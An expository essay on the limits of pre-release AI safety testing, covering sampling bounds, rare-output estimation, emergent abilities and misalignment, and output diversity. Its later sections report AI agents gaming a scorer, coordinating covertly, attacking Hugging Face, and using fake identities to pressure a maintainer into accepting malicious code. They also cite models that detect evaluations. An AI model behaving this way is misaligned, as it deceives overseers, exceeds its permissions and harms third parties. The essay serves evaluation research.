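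Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used a related bound on real traffic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They audited about 700,000 ChatGPT replies after the release of GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misbehaviour. They assumed that at most ten new types existed and that the audit would detect any type that occurred at least ten times. A type that truly occurs in one reply in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average in such a sample, and fewer than ten times with a probability of about 0.5 percent. With ten possible types, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5 percent. The audit therefore supports the claim that any new type occurs in fewer than about one reply in 35,000.

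The rule of three would give a bound about seven times lower for the same sample, because it assumes that graders catch every failure. The higher figure is more realistic, since an unfamiliar kind of failure may have to recur before anyone sees a pattern. Even at that bound, 10 million replies could contain almost 290 cases of each new type. There is also little evidence for the assumption that the audit notices any type after ten cases. Williams and colleagues cite one case in which their audit, applied in retrospect, would have caught a new and fairly common fault in the earlier model GPT-5.1.

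### When use differs from the tests

All of these calculations assume that later outputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones. That assumption fails if testers write forty thousand questions in medicine, law, chemistry and finance, as in the earlier chatbot example, because the questions reflect what the testers considered important. Neither the rule of three nor the Good–Turing estimate would then apply to questions from beekeepers.

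Even a fair sample of past questions goes out of date. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new tools and seasonal habits among the causes. People who want forbidden instructions will also reword their requests until one works, so a sample of ordinary use is least representative of the questions that matter most for safety.

Rewording a request can greatly change the risk of a harmful reply, even when the rewording isn't meant to trick the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used another model to write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the paraphrase most likely to produce one. A tester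 who tried only the original wording would have learned almost nothing about the risk from that request.

The assumption also fails if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from evaluations or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the records from each traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4 percent of the records from real conversations.

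They address this by building tests from real use. They take the opening of a past ChatGPT conversation, remove the old model's next reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. A grader model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share in which it finds misbehaviour serves as a forecast of the rate after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

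The forecasts were informative but not precise. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92 percent of comparable cases, compared with 54 percent for a standard set of difficult prompts. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 did not support the study's main hypothesis, that they would be more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The team predicted that the model would use the browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web in 1.7 replies per 100,000, but found that it did so in 35.2.

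Williams and colleagues separated the errors caused by old conversations from those caused by an imperfect copy of the working environment, such as tools that responded differently. The imperfect copy caused most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect copy, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. When they replaced recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

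So for ordinary chat, the sampling assumption is false but close enough to be useful, at least from one release to the next. This supports the view that people's questions next month will mostly resemble this month's. However, the study left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, and it mainly tracked known kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues also warn against applying it to sudden changes in what a model can do. A novelty search would be an even harder case, because its scoring rule steers it away from whatever the sample contained.

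### Failures too rare for any test set

A representative sample can still be too small to reveal rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out that people use language models so much that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent afterwards.

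Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied an early and deliberately simple version of the problem. They took three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and asked how often random input would make each model produce a particular token. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, and kept only tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method then had only 65,536 runs of the model, so random sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

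The most accurate methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from an altered distribution where the rare output is more common, then corrects for the alteration. An input that is 10,000 times more common in the altered distribution counts as one ten-thousandth of a case each time it appears. Another method recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than random sampling.

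Recombination does not require anyone to find an input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function used in cryptography. Nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a chosen result, but the probability of that result is easy to estimate because the function's results behave like random numbers. An evaluator can therefore sometimes estimate the probability of an output that they could never produce for inspection. The experiments are far from real use, since the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens and the "behaviour" was a single token, which a simple filter could block.

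In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial chatbots. A chatbot can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that one reply to it shows a given behaviour. A query that never produces the behaviour in testing may still have a small probability of producing it. The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to grow in a regular way as the set grows, so evaluators can extrapolate to larger sets.

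In the pattern that Jones and colleagues use, the highest probability can be written as 10 to the power of −k, where k shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million for 100 queries and one in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. Then k has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast reduces it by another third for each further tenfold increase.

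| Number of queries | k | Highest elicitation probability | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

The method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test set. Jones and colleagues tried it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast the risk of the single most dangerous query, across a range of test sizes, 72 percent came that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low,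 which is the more dangerous kind of error.

These forecasts cover only kinds of output that evaluators have foreseen, because an evaluator has to name a behaviour before measuring its probability. The method then estimates how often a foreseen failure will occur at a scale nobody has tested. The study also assumed that test queries and later queries came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries adapt and that users find new settings, and they leave both to later work.

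Much of the research since then makes the estimates more reliable or reduces the computation they need. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling whole replies took too much computation. Angell and colleagues instead steer a copy of the model toward harmful behaviour by altering its internal activity, sample replies from the copy, and weight them to recover the original model's probabilities. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated questioning, but it requires access to the model's weights.

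They also show that testing one reply per request can understate a model's risk and miss differences between models. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, both gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. With 10,000 replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of the requests and Qwen to 63.9 percent.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same small models as Wu and Hilton and found that the best method depends on which errors matter more. The recombination method tends to overestimate rare probabilities. It scored well when underestimates were penalized heavily, but a new, less biased method did better in most comparisons when both errors counted about equally. For an audit of catastrophic risks, a method that tends to overestimate may be the better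 choice.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that the method of Jones and colleagues can forecast its worst cases more easily. Such work is still needed because OpenAI's simulation loses resolution once events are rare enough, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes.

### Limits on what a system can do

Sampling lets evaluators estimate how often a system fails. They can also rule out some failures by showing that the system lacks the ability to cause them. A chatbot with no connection to an email service cannot send an email, no matter what it is asked or what it writes. Similarly, if an evaluator runs the program-evolving system on an isolated machine, none of its programs can contact an outside server as long as the isolation holds, including programs of kinds that nobody has imagined.

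The same reasoning applies to knowledge and skill. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, fixed before testing, at which a developer has to add protections or hold back a release. One threshold might be the ability to guide an untrained person through making a certain poison. A finding that a model is below this threshold concerns what the model can do, not what it will say. The model may still write alarming nonsense about poisons. A model that has the skill is above the threshold even if it refuses every request in the test.

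This makes the evaluator's task smaller. People could ask for help with the poison in countless ways, but every useful answer involves the same few difficult steps. If the model cannot complete those steps even under the most favourable conditions, the evaluator does not need to predict how people will word their requests.

The weak point is the assumption that the tests bring out the most the model can do. A failed attempt may reflect a poor prompt or a refusal rather than a lack of skill. Testers can search for better prompts or fine-tune the model to draw out the behaviour, but Jones and colleagues note that such a search may find cases too rare to occur in practice, or miss the behaviour because testers tried the wrong kind of input. Only missing the behaviour matters much for a capability threshold, since even a very rare success shows that the model has the ability.

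A finding about a system's abilities also expires if the system gains new ones, whether from tools a developer connects or from tools a self-evolving agent makes for itself. Many harms require no special skill. The chatbot that gives a beekeeper wrong advice about mite treatments would be below any sensible threshold for dangerous capability, so a finding that it is below the threshold would not protect the beekeeper.

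### Checking outputs as they appear

Some safeguards check each output after the system produces it and before the user sees it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a related arrangement, in which a moderation system estimates from a user's prompt whether the reply will violate safety policies, and rejects the prompt if so. In both cases, evaluators have to vouch for the check rather than for each output in advance.

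Checks may be worst at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harm. Suppose a chatbot produces 10,000 harmful replies, 9,000 of familiar kinds and 1,000 of unfamiliar kinds. A filter that catches 99 percent of the familiar ones and half of the unfamiliar ones lets through 90 familiar and 500 unfamiliar replies. The unfamiliar kinds make up a tenth of the harmful replies produced but about 85 percent of those that reach users. An evaluator who had tested the filter only on familiar kinds would have expected 100 harmful replies to get through instead of 590.

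Sampling shares this weakness, because a person or a system has to grade the sample. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that its judges fail to detect. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on the model's written reasoning revealing its intent, and that future models may reason less legibly. Both problems arise because outputs are hard to interpret, rather than because nobody foresaw them.

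### Standards written for narrower systems

Established risk management offers limited help with these assumptions. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe that most standards for managing AI risks address narrow systems and predate general-purpose ones. Under these standards, an organisation first states the system's intended use, likely users and operating conditions, then sets criteria for acceptable risk. This is straightforward for a program that reads X-rays, but *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that a general-purpose model has no single task or distribution of inputs to verify it against.

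Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems by cause. Either researchers have not reached a scientific consensus, current practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations fail to carry out what experts already agree on. The distinction matters for testing before release because better implementation will not help where nobody yet knows which method is sound.

The paper also says that frontier AI, by which it means general-purpose systems, "introduces qualitatively novel challenges". Sheth and colleagues make nearly the same claim for open-ended systems. Ziosi and colleagues think the new challenges begin earlier, with the move from narrow AI to general-purpose models. If they are right, the lack of a fixed task cannot distinguish open-ended systems, because evaluators of ordinary chatbots already work without one.

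## Have general-purpose models surprised their evaluators?

Evaluators of chatbots have no fixed task to test against, which matters mainly if chatbots do unexpected things. Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI developer Anthropic, gathered early evidence that they do. The evidence dates from 2022 and concerns models such as GPT-3, which today's systems have long since surpassed.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" describes four features of these models. General performance improves smoothly as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training data and computation, so a developer can forecast a larger model's average loss before building it. But the ability to do a specific task can appear abruptly. People can ask about any subject, so an ability may stay unknown until someone asks for it. The model's reply to a given question is also hard to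 predict.

Ganguli and colleagues call a model's inputs and outputs "open-ended" to mean only that nothing limits the range of questions and replies. This definition is looser than the one Hughes and colleagues use, because it includes even a chatbot that fails the formal test for novelty.

### Sudden abilities

Their best-known example of an abrupt ability is arithmetic. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8 percent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. DeepMind's model Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed below 30 percent, while the full model, with 280 billion, reached 60 percent.

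A jump like this can happen while average loss falls smoothly, because any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts. Suppose one in a million tokens in the training text is part of the answer to an addition problem. A larger model might cut its loss on those tokens from 8 bits to 0.3 bits, raising the probability it gives the right token from 1 in 256 to about 81 percent. This would lower its average loss by less than 8 millionths of a bit, which is too little to notice. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a single day.

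Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered another explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). In the passage quoted in *Emergence* (2025), they attribute the jumps to the researcher's choice of metric rather than to fundamental changes in the models. Suppose an answer has four digits, the model gets each digit right independently, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. If the model gets 30 percent of digits right, it scores 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent. At 53 percent of digits it scores about 8 percent, and at 94.5 percent about 80 percent. I chose these digit accuracies to match GPT-3's scores, but they show how a fairly gradual improvement can look sudden.

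According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues plotted continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, but allowed that some real discontinuities might exist.

Other researchers have since found jumps that remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their average loss with their scores on 12 test sets. On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. For two of these sets, the team also measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, a continuous quantity, and still found the threshold. A second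 continuous measure, the Brier score, improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily mean the models were getting better at the task.

Chance also affects whether and when a model acquires an ability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small language models of five sizes, with ten models of each size that differed only in their random starting values. Some of the smaller models never learned a task that required repeating a sequence, while all ten at each of the two largest sizes did. Those that learned it did so abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, though larger models tended to learn earlier. A developer could therefore estimate the odds that a planned model will acquire such an ability without knowing whether it will. The models and tasks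 were very simple, so the size of this effect in commercial systems is uncertain.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Some reported jumps probably come from all-or-nothing scoring, while others have passed stricter checks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across different metrics, prompts and subsets of the data, and if researchers can identify a mechanism.

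However, the outcome of this dispute has limited bearing on safety testing. The dispute is about forecasting a large model's abilities from smaller ones, and an evaluator who has the finished model can test its arithmetic directly. It also concerns only tasks that somebody already measures, so a smooth curve for addition would not have helped anyone foresee a use of the model that nobody had thought to measure.

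### Abilities nobody had asked about

AI Dungeon, a fantasy game through which players reached GPT-3's other abilities, is one case of this. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately created another by asking language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They chose this task, which they considered an improper use of a language model, to show how a harmful ability might appear without anyone intending it.

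The experiment used records of defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial program called COMPAS had already scored for risk. The team gave the models short descriptions of defendants. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS. The models also reproduced a racial bias. When the description included race, the largest model's false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and the ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

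Both programs were unreliable, and Ganguli and colleagues warn that the records contain errors and biases. Still, the models had acquired some ability at a task nobody had built them for. This ability had not been tested before, but a test could reveal it, since the evaluators found it as soon as they looked.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, provides a closer test of foresight. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the model's answers included statements that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world, although no such statements appeared in the training examples. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

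In a control, Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The effect therefore depended on both the code and what the examples implied about the programmer's intent.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. The original study found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that the team had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions that it had registered in advance. Later experiments have used other training material. For example, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8 percent for a model fine-tuned on medical material, 34.5 percent for one fine-tuned on financial material and 27.3 percent for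 one fine-tuned on sports, over 1,344 answers each.

These rates are not directly comparable, because different judges and scoring thresholds can give very different results for the same answers, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it in both training runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor properties of the training data, such as answer length, could change the results considerably.

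Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a pre-registered survey of experts "failed to predict this result". The survey is better evidence than researchers' later recollections, because people who know a result often believe they would have foreseen it. Some individual experts may have guessed correctly, but the survey comes closer than any of the other cases to showing that evaluators as a group did not anticipate a behaviour.

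A result that nobody predicted may still be predictable. Li and colleagues recorded models' internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training material tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always got more harmful answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment score afterwards.

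This result has limits. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts, and their main test kept only prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. Distance also ranks prompts without predicting how often a new model will misbehave. Above all, the researchers knew about emergent misalignment when they designed the measure, whereas an evaluator in 2024 could have computed the same distances but had no reason to.

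By contrast, the effect would have been easy to detect. If 6 percent of answers to unrelated questions are misaligned, 50 independent questions will produce at least one misaligned answer about 95 percent of the time. But someone who fine-tunes a model to write code is likely to test it on code.

### Agents in July 2026

More recent cases involve agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a given program through a particular flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate what followed, and describes it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

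OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but on 8 July some began to communicate on a shared message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many were looking for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them on impossible tasks. On 11 July, agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and about 700 took part. METR concludes that they seemed to be seeking information about how the scorer worked, more than the answers themselves. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

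The agents used unfamiliar methods only to get a passing score, so none of this required a reward for novelty.

The incident also shows a weakness in sampling that doesn't arise with separate chatbot conversations. The rule of three assumes independent trials, but here one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board. Testing a thousand agents one at a time might have revealed some attempts to cheat, but little about what a thousand agents would do together.

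The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on AI analysis, which they describe as often unreliable. Their report can't settle how much warning OpenAI had, because earlier incidents during training were outside its scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to establish whether such misbehaviour emerges suddenly or unexpectedly, and whether particular training runs reinforced it.

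Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. In 10 of these runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

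AISI says the activity occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate", but advises caution in interpreting the incident. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and errors in some task descriptions led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. It's also unclear when the agents understood that their actions were real. AISI nevertheless attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence in completing the assigned task, which again involves no search for novelty.

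### What exactly did nobody anticipate?

Whether a model surprised its evaluators depends on how specifically one describes what it did. Researchers had warned for years about *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Amodei and colleagues discussed it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. In those general terms, the Hugging Face attack was an example of a well-known problem. But those warnings did not mention hundreds of agents organising themselves and attacking an outside company to learn about a scorer.

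The useful level of description for measuring coverage lies between these two. If all reward hacking counted as one kind, an evaluator who had studied an agent that edits a single test file could claim to have covered 700 agents that attack a company. Sorting by harm separates these cases and leads to a different verdict on each.

| Case | What people already knew or expected | What they missed | How a test could reveal it |
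|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending | Larger models gain new abilities | This particular ability | Ask the finished model |
| Emergent misalignment | Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals | Insecure code can lead to hostility on unrelated subjects | Ask questions unrelated to the training |
| Hugging Face attack | Systems exploit flaws in scoring | Large groups of agents may organise an attack on an outside company | Run many agents together in isolation |
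| AISI runs | Internet access carries some risk | Agents may deceive and target real people | Simulate the people and organisations |

The AISI case is partly one of misjudged risk. The institute had considered the danger of giving agents internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier models, but it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Others had also noticed the general pattern. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026), called the incident an example of "genie behavior", a term he was already using.

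Once evaluators have seen a new kind of behaviour, they can add it to their tests. On 28 September, two months after its staff discovered the July incident, AISI published an evaluation of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. In simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such activity more often than the company's earlier models. By the autumn, an evaluator that updated its tests could therefore measure behaviour that tests fixed in June could not.

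None of these cases was clearly unforeseeable. Each fits a broader pattern that somebody had described or that researchers could later test for. This is only weak reassurance, because it is easy to call something foreseeable after it has happened. Suppose an evaluator can list a thousand plausible kinds of misconduct but has the budget to test only 50. Even if the list is complete, 950 kinds remain untested, and the evaluator may have no good way of knowing which matter. General-purpose models create this problem even without a novelty search.

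### From cases to rates

The cases show that a system doesn't have to seek novelty to produce kinds of output its evaluators did not foresee. This rules out the strongest version of the view that the problem is special to open-ended AI, but it does not show that the problem is as large in systems that don't seek novelty as in those that do.

One reason is that the number of known cases depends on how much people use a system. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion replies, of which one in a million is of an unforeseen kind, and a program-evolving system produces a million programs, of which one in a thousand is of an unforeseen kind. Each system then produces 1,000 unforeseen outputs. Counting incidents would make the two systems look equally hard to assess, although the rate is a thousand times higher in the second. Researchers are also more likely to write about a surprise than about a test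 that went as expected, so published cases are weak evidence about rates.

In the AISI report, agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8 percent of all runs and about 21 percent of the runs with Mythos 5. These figures come from difficult and sometimes faulty tasks with the usual filters switched off, so they can't be applied to a public chatbot. Nobody ran a novelty-seeking system under the same conditions for comparison. The runs were also not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind.

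That sharing also makes the two agent incidents less clear as evidence about general-purpose models. The Hugging Face agents built up a common store of messages, and each agent's actions depended partly on what others had already put there. The underlying models were general-purpose and were not rewarded for novelty, but the group kept changing, unlike a chatbot that starts every conversation afresh. Some of the surprise may therefore come from accumulated memory, which is closer to the problem of systems that change themselves.

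The cases also do not show how coverage changes over time. The institute's outdated judgement about internet access suggests that tests of general-purpose models can become outdated when developers release more capable ones. Researchers would have to follow both kinds of system over the same number of outputs to find out whether coverage falls faster when a system is rewarded for novelty. They would also need to know how varied an ordinary model's outputs are to begin with, which they cannot infer from a few striking incidents.

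## How varied and how new are the outputs of language models?

Researchers have mostly measured the variety of a chatbot's outputs by giving it the same prompt many times and comparing the answers. In these tests, the answers are often very alike. If they were as varied as the outputs of systems built to seek novelty, that would strongly support the view that all general-purpose AI shares the problem of unassessable novelty.

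### One prompt, many answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered about 26,000 questions with no single right answer from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They put 100 of these questions to more than 70 models, took 50 answers to each question from each model, and discussed 25 of the models in detail. To compare answers, they converted each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the cosine similarity between pairs of lists. The similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

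When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social-media page about success and wealth. Even with min-p sampling, a way of choosing each word that is meant to increase variety, 61.2 percent of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8.

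*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts distinct answers instead. Two answers are distinct if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count. The team trained a classifier to apply this definition and used it on ten answers from each of 20 models to each of 1,100 prompts. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76 distinct answers in ten, and GPT-4o gave 2.88. The classifier makes many mistakes. *NoveltyBench* reports its agreement with human labels as 79 percent in one place and 71 percent in another.

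Larger models tended to give less varied answers. The smallest Llama 3 model gave 6.74 distinct answers in ten and the largest gave 3.20. But the smallest scored lower once the team also took quality into account, so many of its extra answers were probably of little use.

Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers as a group were more varied than those of most of the models. They named eight different cars as the best to buy in 2023, whereas all five GPT-4o answers that the paper prints recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. But this compares a group of people with a single model, and as *NoveltyBench* acknowledges, any one person would probably name the same car every time.

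### Is time always a river?

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers from 25 models formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and added eleven other topics. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with the original result, but they dispute what that number means.

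A language model recorded what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them, and the rest included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and many rarer images. A river appeared in 90.2 percent of the answers that the original team shared from 43 of its models. Weaving appeared in only 3.3 percent, so the answers had one dominant image and many rare ones, not two clusters. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics.

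Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated questions, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. In one version of their paper, they call these pairs a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't establish that two answers share an idea. Still, pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, which suggests that some of the repetition is real.

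People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so nobody knows how much of this repetition is peculiar to language models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online as a baseline, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The gap between people and models also depends on the task, according to the research that *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) notes that earlier studies of poetry concentrated on highly conventional forms, where repetition is to be expected, and neglected free verse.

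### Why training narrows the answers

Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In a later stage, *preference training*, they reward it for the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this stage reduces variety because raters like familiar text. They model the reward for answer y to prompt x as

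r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise.

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives it, and α is the strength of the raters' bias toward typical answers. To estimate α, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The more typical answer in a pair tended to get a higher helpfulness rating, and the team estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure typicality.

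Preference training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. Among answers that are equally good, the best policy under this reward is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, so γ is 3. If the base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the trained model tells them with probabilities of about 78, 17 and 5 percent. An equally good answer that was 100 times less likely than the favourite becomes a million times less likely. A test of a few thousand samples would almost certainly miss that answer, so the narrowing makes the model look more predictable in a test even though it can still give unusual answers.

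Preference training can't be the whole cause. The same paper measured the variety of one open model's outputs at successive stages of training, using a score based on how dissimilar its continuations of poems were. The score for the model, Tulu-3, fell from 45.4 percent before fine-tuning to 20.8 percent after fine-tuning on examples, and then to 10.8 percent after preference training. About 70 percent of the loss therefore came before preference training.

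Other work suggests different causes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety but preference training reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's repeated use of a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. The main cause of low variety may differ from model to model.

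### Recovering variety with a prompt

*Verbalized sampling* asks the model for several answers at once, each with its probability, instead of one. In creative writing, this raised the diversity score by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. On Tulu-3 after preference training, it kept 66.8 percent of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8 percent for an ordinary request. In another test, ordinary requests for the name of a US state kept producing California and Texas, while verbalized sampling produced states in roughly the proportions found in a large body of training text. Since the method changes only the prompt, the model must have retained this variety.

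Asking for several answers may increase variety more than asking for their probabilities does. Human raters scored the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, jokes requested as a list scored 2.93, and lists with probabilities scored 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling, which asks for both, was no better than asking a model to list all the answers it could.

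Telling a model to be original is less effective. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt, one of which told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. In *NoveltyBench*, a standing instruction to give each user a novel answer also had little effect.

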